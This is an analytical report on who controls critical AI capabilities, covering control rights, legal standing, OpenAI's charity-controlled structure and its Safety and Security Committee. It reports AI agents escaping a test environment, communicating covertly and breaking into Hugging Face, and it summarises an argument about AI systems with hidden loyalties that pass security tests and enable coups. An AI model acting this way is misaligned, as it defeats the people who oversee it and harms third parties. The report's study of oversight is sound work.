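# Control of critical AI capabilities by private funders, charities and neutral bodies

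## What it means to control an AI capability, and to answer for it

Most work in artificial intelligence depends on resources that only a few organisations hold. Frontier models, the most capable at any given time, run on computing clusters that can cost billions of dollars. Businesses, researchers and governments use these models through accounts that the developer can close. Few people have both the expertise and the access to test them. Programmers share code and models through a handful of platforms, and their tools work together because someone maintains the technical standards.

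Some of the holders are ordinary companies. Others are charities, trusts, single owners or neutral bodies, which hold a shared resource and promise to favour none of the competitors that use it. Charitable or neutral status is a weak reason for trust on its own, though people often rely on it because a charity has no shareholders to enrich and a neutral host does not compete with its users. A charity can be harder to challenge in court than a listed company, and a body with no owners may have nobody who can dismiss its board. An outsider's powers over a holder depend on charters, contracts and a few provisions of company and trust law.

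### What makes a capability critical

A critical AI capability is a model, computing cluster, testing capacity, platform or standard that many others depend on and cannot quickly replace. This definition excludes a popular chatbot with ten close substitutes and a unique tool that only one laboratory needs.

Judging whether an AI provider can be replaced is harder than it looks. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, points out that several competing models may all rely on the same cloud provider or chip supplier, so a customer who changes models may still depend on the same company. Changing cloud providers means moving data, rebuilding security procedures and retraining staff. He finds the danger to people's rights greatest where four conditions meet: the service matters to economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are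 opaque, and nobody can get them effectively reviewed. The first two conditions make a capability critical, and the last two are failures of accountability, which a holder could in principle fix while keeping everything it has. The provider's size is not one of the conditions. The article is a narrative review with no measurements of its own, so it can help sort cases but cannot show that a particular holder has done harm.

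### Ownership, funding and control

Ownership is a claim on a company's profits and on the proceeds if someone buys it. Funding is the money that keeps the work going. A control right is a legal or practical power to decide how a capability is used. In a corner shop, one person usually has all three, which is why people don't distinguish between them in everyday speech.

An invented AI developer, Alder, has 1,000 shares. Investors hold 990 ordinary shares, and the founder holds ten shares of a special class. Alder's certificate of incorporation, the founding document it files with the state, gives the special class the right to elect all five directors. A cloud company that owns no shares pays four-fifths of Alder's costs under a long-term contract. If Alder distributes $100 million in profit, the investors receive $99 million and the founder $1 million. If the board has to decide whether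 an army may use Alder's model, neither the investors nor the cloud company has a vote. The founder can replace any director who votes against the founder's wishes, and the cloud company can decline to renew its contract.

This arrangement is not unusual. Under the *Directors and Officers* subchapter of the Delaware Code, which governs many large US companies, a certificate of incorporation may let one class of shares elect directors, and only that class can then remove those directors without cause. Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* explains that only shareholders can dismiss a director, so the other directors cannot. Delaware's Court of Chancery restated this rule in 2010 when it struck down a proposed bylaw to shrink a company's board.

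Delaware law also recognises the founder as a "controlling stockholder". A person qualifies with a majority of the votes, the right to choose a majority of the board, or at least a third of the votes plus enough managerial authority to have the same effect. Their share of the profits is irrelevant. The status matters if, for example, Alder buys a building from its founder, because investors can then challenge the deal in court unless it was fair, or unless properly informed, disinterested directors or shareholders approved it. This protection is aimed at self-dealing, so it does not cover a decision about which army or laboratory may use the model, since the founder gains nothing from that decision that other shareholders do not.

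### Five routes to control

A funder who pays for most of an organisation's work can influence it by threatening to stop. The harder it would be to replace the funder, the stronger the threat. The funder need not write the threat into a contract or even say it. Marciniak describes how free cloud credits give universities tools they couldn't otherwise afford, but draw research towards subjects that suit the provider's platform. Researchers may then depend on a company for the tools they need to check its claims.

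The most familiar route to control is holding votes. A majority of votes normally decides who sits on the board. Companies can issue some shares with ten votes each and others with one, so a shareholder can hold most of the votes without owning most of the shares.

A party can have the right to appoint directors without having a say in other matters. Companies often attach this right to a special voting share, which carries votes or appointment rights but little or no claim on profits. A minority of directors can also control a board, because a Delaware company's certificate of incorporation can give some directors more votes than others. On a board of five, two directors with two votes each can outvote three directors with one vote each, by four to three.

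The holder of an asset that others need can refuse them, charge them or make them wait, even if it has no position inside their organisations. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, identifies computing power, cloud services, model development and deployment as the main chokepoints of frontier AI, and says they are held by a few firms in a few countries, under the control of "a handful of men".

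Whoever sets the terms of access decides who may use a capability, for what purpose, and who monitors them. A provider's terms of service can define which research is allowed, how long the provider keeps a user's data and when it may suspend an account. Marciniak calls this private governance when the terms are socially important and the people bound by them cannot realistically negotiate. Whoever sets the terms often owns the asset too, but a standards body may own hardly anything and still determine which products can work together.

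### Who can sue, and who supervises

Standing is the legal right to bring a particular claim to court. Someone without it can take good evidence of wrongdoing to the press or an official, but cannot get a judge to hear the case. Who has standing varies widely between the legal forms that AI organisations use.

In the US, a charity is a nonprofit under section 501(c)(3) of the federal tax code. It must serve a public purpose, and it is either a public charity, which normally draws support from many sources, or a private foundation, which often has a single donor. A charity can also control a business, as OpenAI's charity does by appointing the company's board. State attorneys general supervise charities and can sue on the public's behalf, while the Internal Revenue Service checks that they still qualify for their tax exemption. Members of the public generally have no standing to sue, but judge-made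 common law makes an exception for people with a "special interest" in a charitable trust. Florida has narrowed that exception. Once the attorney general has asserted authority over a charitable trust run from the state, nobody else may represent the general public's interest in it, according to the Florida Senate's *Florida Trust Code* (2025) summary. This rule covers one kind of charity in one state, but it shows that protecting the public's interest can depend heavily on one official's decision to act or to settle.

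A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must consider more than profit. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires them to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. The affected people cannot enforce this requirement because the directors owe them no duty. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and only if the plaintiffs together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares on the day they file. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they need at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

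For a large company that difference is enormous. Suppose a PBC is worth $100 billion and all its shares have the same value. While it is private, its challengers need $2 billion of stock. After it lists, $2 million is enough, or 0.002% of the company. An ordinary Delaware corporation sets no minimum holding for a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, as Open Casebook, a collection of online legal textbooks, notes. The PBC form therefore adds a duty and, along with it, a barrier to enforcing that duty. (The barrier applies to claims about the balance. A small shareholder can still sue over, for example, self-dealing.)

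Even when plaintiffs clear the threshold, the standard is lenient toward directors. A director satisfies the balancing duty by making an informed, disinterested decision, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve of it. Where there is no conflict of interest, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the certificate provides otherwise, so the company can shield its directors from paying damages. The subchapter does not assign any public official to supervise the balance. The company must report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but publication is optional, and the board itself chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring progress.

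Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses a purpose trust to choose directors. The beneficiaries of an ordinary private trust can go to court if the trustees misbehave, but a purpose trust serves a stated aim and has no named beneficiaries, so someone else has to hold the trustees to that aim. Delaware's statute, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, gives this job to an "enforcer" appointed under the trust's terms or, failing that, by the Court of Chancery. A person whose interest in the purpose goes beyond that of the general public can ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer. The Delaware General Assembly also allowed the trust's terms to give the enforcer or another person exclusive standing, so whoever drafts the terms can choose in advance the only person able to sue over them. An attorney general's authority over charitable trusts does not ordinarily extend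 to noncharitable purpose trusts.

The commercial foundation, common in Denmark, controls a business and has no owners, so no shareholder can sue its board or vote it out. A public body, the Danish Business Authority, supervises it. A membership association is closer to a company. In a Delaware corporation without stock, members elect and remove the board, as shareholders would, unless the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. Members are also the natural people to bring a complaint about how the corporation is run. Companies that use the association's standards without joining do not have that position. Many technology associations are business leagues rather than charities, so they are largely outside attorneys general's supervision of charitable assets.

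### Three tests of accountability

The same three questions apply to all of these forms: who outside the organisation can obtain information about what it does, who can forbid or reverse its decisions, and who can remove the people who make them? "Outside" must mean independent of whoever holds control. Alder's founder can dismiss every director, but that power is a form of control and does not make Alder accountable to anyone else.

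The answers often differ for a single organisation. Chesterman reports that in 2026 the Trump administration, worried about cybersecurity, provided for government scrutiny of frontier models before their release. The scheme was voluntary and its benchmarking process classified. Officials could learn something about a model, but the public learned much less, and nobody gained the power to stop a release. US export controls on advanced chips do give the government a power to forbid, because they can deny foreign developers the hardware that frontier models need. However, the extent of that power changes with the administration. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended the controls to the weights of certain closed models (the numerical values that a model acquires in training, without which nobody can run it). The Trump administration declined to enforce the wider rule that contained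 those controls and moved to rescind it, though it kept and adapted the controls on chips.

Removal is the bluntest power and often the rarest. An attorney general may be able to investigate a charity and take it to court without having any say in who normally sits on its board. A legal power may also never have stopped anything. It might still deter a board from some decisions, but decisions that a board quietly dropped leave little trace, so a record of use is better evidence of control than a clause in a charter.

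### The argument of *AI-Enabled Coups*

Much of the concern over concentrated control is about prices, fair access and the treatment of users. A graver concern is that AI more broadly capable than humans could allow a very small group, or even one person, to seize control of a state, including an established democracy. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue this in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought.

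The argument starts from the premise that nobody has ever taken or kept power alone. A general who plans a coup needs officers to pass on the order and soldiers to obey it, and afterwards needs officials to collect taxes and technicians to keep the electricity on. Any of these people can refuse, stall or warn someone. If AI systems could do their jobs, the plotters could go ahead even if all of them refused.

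Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could happen. Political or military leaders could openly replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to them personally rather than to the law or the institution. The head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into its systems, so that military robots, for example, pass every security test and later turn on the government that bought them. Or a few senior people could keep exclusive access to AI with superhuman skill in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and cyberattack, and use it to gain power until a coup became feasible.

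They therefore propose that developers set and enforce rules against such misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share frontier systems with multiple stakeholders, so that no one faction has them to itself. They also propose that governments adopt principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee frontier projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers.

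Nearly every step of the argument is conditional. It assumes AI that can replace soldiers and administrators as well as programmers, systems that carry out unlawful orders, and a lead that rivals cannot close in time. No coup of this kind has happened, so the argument cannot be checked against past cases. A weaker version assumes much less. Employees who object to what their company is doing can resign, strike or talk to journalists, and this informal limit on its leaders weakens as AI takes over more of the work, whether or not anyone is planning a coup.

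One objection to spreading powerful AI widely is that it makes another kind of disaster more likely. If each of *n* holders independently has a probability *p* of misusing a model catastrophically in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an invented *p* of one in a thousand, the yearly risk is about 1% for ten holders and 63% for a thousand. Real holders are not independent or equally dangerous, but it is hard to dispute that the risk rises with their number, and a developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall them. This is a strong objection to releasing everything to everyone, but a weaker one to sharing with multiple stakeholders, since even ten separate holders would end a monopoly. However, someone would have to choose those ten, and would thereby hold the most valuable kind of control right.

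Others reply that taking AI out of private hands would only move the concentration of power. A government already commands the army and the police, and exclusive control of frontier AI would add to that. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar largely agree, since they count heads of state and generals among the possible plotters. This risk is one reason for governments to buy from more than one supplier. Chesterman mentions a public dispute in 2026 between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked that the military not use Claude for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance. Critics of private control can fairly object that nobody elected Amodei to make military policy, but if the department had owned Claude, there would have been no supplier to make the request.

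## OpenAI: a charity that appoints the company's board

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, belongs mostly to investors and employees, but a charity chooses its directors. OpenAI began as only the charity, which its founders registered in Delaware in 2015 as a nonprofit without shareholders. The charity's stated purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, "benefits all of humanity" and does not serve "the private gain of any person". *An Open Letter*, by a coalition of legal advocates called Not For Private Gain, is based on the distinction between OpenAI's attempt to build AGI and its legal purpose, which is to ensure that AGI goes well for people, whoever builds it.

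### The capped-profit company and the dismissal of Sam Altman

Training large models cost more than donors would give, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could raise money from investors. The charity controlled the subsidiary, and Not For Private Gain points out that the subsidiary's operating agreement put the charitable mission above all else. A cap limited what each investor could earn. For the first investors it was 100 times their money, so a stake of $10 million could return at most $1 billion. Any profit beyond the caps belonged to the charity. The charity also reserved AGI for itself, so Microsoft, the largest investor, had rights to OpenAI's technology but not to AGI.

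In November 2023, four of the charity's six directors used the board's control of the company to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, and also removed him from the board. They said he had not been consistently candid with them. The charity owned about 2% of the company's equity at the time, according to press reports cited in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The size of the stake did not affect the directors' legal authority, which came from the charity's control of the subsidiary.

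Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned, and some investors considered suing. Within five days Altman was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. WilmerHale, a law firm that OpenAI hired, concluded in 2024 that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

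The board gave way because the staff and Microsoft could leave it in charge of a company with few employees and no obvious source of money. No court or regulator overruled it. The employees used their freedom to leave, which people often count as a limit on a company's leaders, to restore the chief executive. The charity kept its legal powers, but any later board would know that the last one to use them against the chief executive had to give way.

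### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that would run the business alone. The charity would have become a minority shareholder with a staff for projects in health care, education and science. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review two months earlier. She and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to change the plan, and in May 2025 it announced that the charity would stay in control. In a letter to Bonta's office that month, OpenAI (2025) said the charity's board had made the decision after talks with civic leaders and both attorneys general.

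The profit caps went all the same. They "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", OpenAI explained, but many companies were now building AGI, and it wanted a normal structure in which everyone held stock. The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The charity became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. Not For Private Gain compared the result with the old structure and with the first proposal. Its main findings were these:

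| | 2019 to October 2025 | Proposal of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity's control of the business | Control of management | A minority shareholder's votes | Appointment of directors and approval of safety and security decisions |
| Mission comes before profit | In all decisions | In none | In safety and security decisions |
| Charity's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profit above the caps | Roughly 9–19%, going by press reports | 26%, plus a right to more shares |
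| Control of AGI | Reserved for the charity | Not mentioned | No separate right |

The coalition judged the outcome substantially better than the proposal but worse than what had existed before. OpenAI's announcement, *Built to benefit everyone*, described the new structure as "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". The two judgments are compatible because the coalition compared OpenAI with its own past, while OpenAI compared itself with its competitors.

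### Who can appoint and remove the company's directors

The Foundation holds two kinds of stock. Its ordinary shares made up 26% of the company when the restructuring closed. Microsoft had roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors had the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation's control comes from its Class N common stock, which is an example of the special voting share. The Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the company's board.

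The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI also signed, sets out the powers attached to Class N shares. The Foundation's board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors and can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or governance guidelines, merge or sell material assets, issue more Class N shares, or weaken the rights of existing ones. It also needs approval to give other shares a vote on directors, except in some acquisitions.

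Only the Foundation can appoint directors, but it is not alone in being able to remove them. According to Not For Private Gain, the certificate of incorporation also lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, although shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Some coverage, including Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, wrongly described both powers as exclusive to the Foundation. On removal, OpenAI's own summary of its structure mentions only the Foundation's power.

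Shareholders would find this power to remove directors hard to use. If each ordinary share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its whole 26% against a removal, nine-tenths of the remaining shares would have to be voted in favour to reach the required 66.7%. At the October 2025 percentages, the other shareholders could not succeed without Microsoft. On a board of nine, a very broad alliance of investors could remove three directors in a year, for example because it thought them too devoted to the mission, but the Foundation would choose their replacements.

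The memorandum does not give any outsider the power to dismiss the Foundation's directors. It also lets them decide whether to give up the Class N shares, though doing so would presumably count as a change of control, which requires advance notice to the attorney general.

### What the attorneys general required

California's memorandum and Delaware's Statement of No Objection contain largely the same conditions. The Delaware attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

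The most important condition requires OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, whereas directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation balance the mission against other interests. If a new model would earn billions but might help someone attack a power grid, the directors are not allowed to weigh the revenue against the danger.

The condition has two weaknesses. A director who sincerely believes that the mission depends on OpenAI staying ahead of less careful rivals can vote for a risky release without mentioning shareholders. It is also unclear what counts as "safety and security", because OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase. Not For Private Gain criticized the condition for not explicitly covering other decisions where money and mission might conflict, such as lobbying.

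The Safety and Security Committee is a committee of the Foundation's board, so its members owe their duty to the charity. It oversees how the company develops and releases models. It can require precautions, including a halt to a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The California Attorney General also required a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Neither that contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority is public.

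The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, but can attend all its meetings as an observer. He receives whatever the company regularly sends its directors, as well as anything else it sends them about safety. But if managers do not tell the company's board about a problem, they need not tell the chair either. The Foundation can ask for such information itself, since the company must supply any staff, research and technology the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

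Other conditions keep the attorneys general informed. The Foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a material reduction in the Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The 21 days do not start until the notice is complete, and the attorney general can hire experts to study the proposed change at the Foundation's expense. The notice gives the attorney general time to go to court, but not a veto. Members of the Foundation's board must be available to meet California's officials twice a year, and the company's senior managers must be available to meet them every quarter.

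### Two boards with mostly the same members

Until September 2026, every director of the Foundation also sat on the company's board except Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI's stated reason for the overlap is "to avoid fragmented governance". An advantage of the overlap is that directors who also sit on the company's board know far more about the business than a separate group of part-time overseers would.

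The charity would have difficulty acting against the company. If the Foundation's board considered dismissing the company's directors, most of those voting would be deciding whether to dismiss themselves. Not For Private Gain adds that if the shared directors are loyal mainly to the company, Class N does little for the charity and mostly protects those directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The coalition cites a *Financial Times* report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the charity as a defence against a takeover bid by Elon Musk. Such a defence can protect a mission as well as the people in office, so the shares' origin does not show which of these they are meant to protect. But the critics are right that the value of Class N depends almost entirely on who sits on the Foundation's board.

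The attorneys general also required a majority of independent directors on the company's board. An independent director cannot be an employee or a manager, and cannot have a relationship that the board decides might compromise their judgment. Not For Private Gain (2026) counted six people with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market among the ten on the Foundation's board in early September 2026. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, lead the banks Nubank and BNY, which are OpenAI customers.

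The critics' website *OpenAI Report Card* alleges a pattern of self-dealing. It cites, for example, a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares. The shareholdings alone do not prove that the contract was bad. That would require evidence about the price and who took part in the decision. The memorandum requires conflict-of-interest policies, but by September OpenAI had not disclosed the details of its policies.

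The two states had also given OpenAI one year to appoint a second director who would serve only the charity. On 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, OpenAI named Paul Christiano, a researcher known for his work on keeping AI systems under human control. After his appointment, two of the eleven directors did not also sit on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card* counts the condition as met, but describes the timing as closer to public relations than to good governance.

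California requires that "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair serve only on the nonprofit's board. Whether OpenAI meets this condition depends on what "current" means. If it means someone already on the board in October 2025, a newcomer such as Christiano does not qualify, and an existing director should have given up a seat on the company's board. If it means anyone on the board when the deadline arrives, Christiano qualifies. The Delaware Department of Justice described its own version as requiring at least two directors who do not serve on the company's board, and the Foundation now has two.

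In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and called the figures subjective beliefs. He was joining the Safety and Security Committee because he thought OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it responded well, and he found the committee's members serious about the problem. He also asked outsiders to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". That standard is sensible but hard to apply to the committee, because OpenAI has so far published very little about it.

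### The Safety and Security Committee at work

The best evidence that the committee uses its powers comes from Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Kolter testified at the trial in May 2026 that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that at other times its requests for more information before a final review had also caused delays. He said that nobody had pushed back.

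This is sworn testimony, and it means that the power to delay a release exists in practice as well as in a contract. The public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The published details also do not establish whether the delays came before or after the October 2025 restructuring, so they may be evidence about the old arrangement. Managers may not have resisted because they accept the committee's authority, or because the committee has asked only for what they were willing to give. A case in which the committee stopped a release that management badly wanted would be stronger evidence of its power.

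The committee also seems to have little staff support. Its members are part-time directors, and the company they oversee employs thousands of people. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and those it announced were for grants and general operations. By September, Not For Private Gain had found no public sign of staff working on oversight of the company, and the Foundation had no chief executive. The company's agreement to supply the Foundation with staff and services is not public, so the committee may have help that outsiders can't see. But the Foundation's board makes the final decision on what it needs from the company. If the committee is short of staff, the board has either not asked for them or not enforced its right to them.

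Taylor's testimony at the same trial suggests that the board may not regard this as the charity's job. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The question was about research, which the charity does not need to do in order to oversee the company. But Taylor, the chair of both boards, left out the Foundation's main power over the company when he described what each part of OpenAI was for.

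### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI models. About 1,200 AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Around 700 of them joined the attack, copying private code and stealing internal credentials. They also broke into some of OpenAI's own research systems.

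The number of chances OpenAI had to stop the tests matters for oversight. Not For Private Gain pieced together the sequence of events from OpenAI's disclosures, outside investigations and press reports. The agents had been exchanging messages since 12 May, and a team at OpenAI noticed some of these messages early on but did not understand their significance. On 27 June the staff handling suspicious activity traced it to the test, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI repaired the fault and restarted its cybersecurity tests three days later. OpenAI took about a week after the attack on Hugging Face to realise that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion publicly and reported it to the police. OpenAI had not been using its systems for monitoring models' reasoning on these tests.

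The public does not know whether the committee was aware of any of this before the attack. The company may not have told the committee about the earlier escapes, or the committee may have known and misjudged the danger when it agreed that testing could continue. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing what it told the committee and when.

The incident also shows a limit to the committee's best-known power, the right to halt a release. That right is useful at the end of development, when managers bring a finished model for review, but these models did their damage while OpenAI was still training and testing them. The California Attorney General's conditions also cover development, so the committee could have required a halt to the tests or better monitoring. To do so, it would have had to learn what was happening within days, and part-time directors can do that only if someone at the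 company is responsible for telling them.

OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee its investigation of the incident. In August the company announced new safeguards and slowed some of its training. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, OpenAI wrote that in September "we paused training and evaluation of our most capable models", "at a real competitive cost". The company was plainly willing to give up some commercial advantage for safety, but it presents the pause as its own choice, so it is unclear whether the committee demanded it, approved it or merely learned of it.

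The incident leads the Not For Private Gain coalition to doubt that the company puts only the mission first in safety decisions, and it rates that condition "potentially noncompliant". The known facts also fit other explanations. Staff who misread a warning in June may have been careless or overworked rather than motivated by profit. California's attorney general has opened an investigation, and his office can ask for records that the critics cannot see.

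### The charity's money

The restructuring raised the Foundation's assets, on paper, from about $14 million at the start of 2025 to $167 billion by 31 December. That total consists of $140.2 billion in the company's equity and rights to a further $26.8 billion in shares. These figures come from a tax filing obtained by the *New York Times*, whose report appears in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). They make the Foundation the largest US charity by estimated assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation.

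In 2025 the OpenAI Foundation awarded about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, or roughly 25 cents for every $1,000 it held at the end of the year. Don Howard, head of the James Irvine Foundation in California, called an early $40.5 million round of grants "an embarrassingly small amount of money", as reported in the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*. Comparing the 2025 grants with year-end assets is a little unfair, because the Foundation had held its new stake for only two months of the year, and shares in an unlisted company are harder than cash to turn into grants.

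In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation said it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year. A private foundation with $167 billion in assets would have to distribute about 5% of them annually, or more than $8 billion. The OpenAI Foundation is a public charity, so that rule does not apply to it. It has also promised $25 billion for health and for "AI resilience", its term for protecting society against the risks of AI, but gave no timetable when it announced the commitment.

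Not For Private Gain approves of the Foundation's chosen fields and of several of the people it has hired to run them. It criticises the Foundation's slow hiring and grantmaking, and worries that the Foundation may pay for things the company would otherwise have paid for. In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a programme to help American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appear to have contributed through their businesses, while OpenAI's contribution came from its charity. Not For Private Gain had warned earlier that the Foundation's resilience programme might avoid research likely to find faults in OpenAI's own models.

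The Foundation's wealth also gives its directors a reason to care about the company's share price. Its rights to more shares include a warrant that pays out if the price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, an average of nearly 17% a year. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the Safety and Security Committee towards speed. The warrant looks like a weak reason to rush any one release, because OpenAI says the warrant's value depends on the share price at the end of the 15 years, and a disaster before then could lower that price more than a few months' delay would. The 26% stake is a more immediate incentive, because its value rises and falls with the company's value from the first day.

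### The mission report and the share listing

The attorneys general required OpenAI Group to publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission, which is more than Delaware law requires of a public benefit corporation. By early September 2026 the company had not published its first report, so for almost all of the structure's first year the public had no official account of how it was working.

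The conditions set only loose requirements for what the report must contain. Ebrahim (2026), a scholar at Tufts University, notes that the board decides both how to weigh the various interests and what to report. A report could therefore list charitable grants and useful products but leave out every disagreement with the committee. Not For Private Gain has asked when the committee used its powers, what it knew before the Hugging Face attack, what staff it has, and how directors who sit on both boards handle conflicts between their duties. OpenAI could answer most of these questions without revealing anything useful to a competitor.

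The share listing is still a plan. In August 2026 OpenAI's chief financial officer told employees that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner. The California Attorney General's memorandum does not require notice of a listing as such. The 21-day rule would apply only if the listing also changed control of the company, its mission, the Class N rights or the location of a headquarters. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the committee's contract will survive the listing.

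If OpenAI sold new shares, it would dilute the ordinary shares that the Foundation can use to resist the removal of a director, though this would not in itself reduce the Foundation's power to appoint directors. The dilution may already have begun in March 2026, when OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. If all of that money bought new shares, the Foundation's stake fell from 26% to about 22.3%, and the proportion of other shares needed to remove a director against its wishes fell from 90% to 86%. The effect would be similar if the Foundation sold some of its own shares to pay for grants.

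A listing would make it much easier for shareholders to sue over how the directors balance profit against the mission. At the March valuation, those suing need about $17 billion of stock between them, but they would need only $2 million once OpenAI was on a national exchange.

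## Who can hold OpenAI's charity to its purpose

The OpenAI Foundation has no shareholders who could sue its directors. Its intended beneficiaries are everyone alive, but hardly any of them could sue over its conduct. Elon Musk, an early donor, did sue OpenAI. State attorneys general and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can act against a charity, and civil-society groups can petition them to do so. By mid-November 2026, no court had ruled on whether OpenAI had kept to its charitable purpose.

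### Elon Musk's lawsuit

Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, gave it $38 million and left its board in 2018. In August 2024, when he owned a competing developer, xAI, he sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman in a federal court in California. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. In its *Notice of Motion and Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), OpenAI asked the judge to reject four claims without a trial: breach of charitable trust, fraud, constructive fraud and unjust enrichment. The claim of breach of charitable trust mattered most for the charity. Such a trust arises when someone hands over property on terms that bind the recipient to a charitable use, and the recipient breaches it by using the property for something else.

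Musk argued that Altman and Brockman had turned gifts to a nonprofit into a business worth more than $800 billion. His lawyer, Steven Molo, compared the business to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). OpenAI replied that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, and that Musk sued because he could not have control. Both sides faced awkward evidence at trial. Brockman had written in his journal that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out. He and Altman told the jury that Musk had demanded control of OpenAI, stopped funding it when they refused, and tried to fold it into his car company, Tesla.

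Most donors would struggle to get to trial. *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies* (2026), which Musk's lawyers filed shortly before his trial began, relies on section 5142 of California's Corporations Code. The section lets certain people ask a court to stop, correct or award damages for a breach of charitable trust: the charity, its officers, directors and members, anyone with a reversionary, contractual or property interest in the assets, and the attorney general or a person he authorises. A past donation is not enough, so the terms of Musk's gifts were central. When Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025 to halt the restructuring immediately, she said the case would depend on whether those gifts had created a charitable trust. Fortune (2025) reported that she seemed inclined to block the conversion if they had.

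The jury never reached that question because it found that Musk had sued too late. The law gave him three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, so he had to show that his claim arose after August 2021. He dated the breach, or at least his knowledge of it, to Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Judge Gonzalez Rogers had twice declined to settle the point herself because the facts were in dispute. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, the nine jurors reached their verdict in less than two hours. The verdict was only advisory, but she accepted it the same day and dismissed the claims, according to the Associated Press's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

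The jurors found that Musk had filed his claims too late, so under the verdict form they stopped there. They made no finding on whether his gifts created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI breached it or whether Microsoft helped. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, called the decision substantive rather than technical because, he said, it meant that Musk had held his claims back to use against a competitor. Molo called it technical. The jury rejected Musk's account of the timing, but Molo is right that the decision does not clear OpenAI of misusing charitable assets.

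It also left open what a court could do about such a breach. Musk had asked the court to award damages to OpenAI's charity and remove Altman from the board. His expert, who traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, had been testifying to the judge for about an hour when the clerk announced that the jury had reached a verdict.

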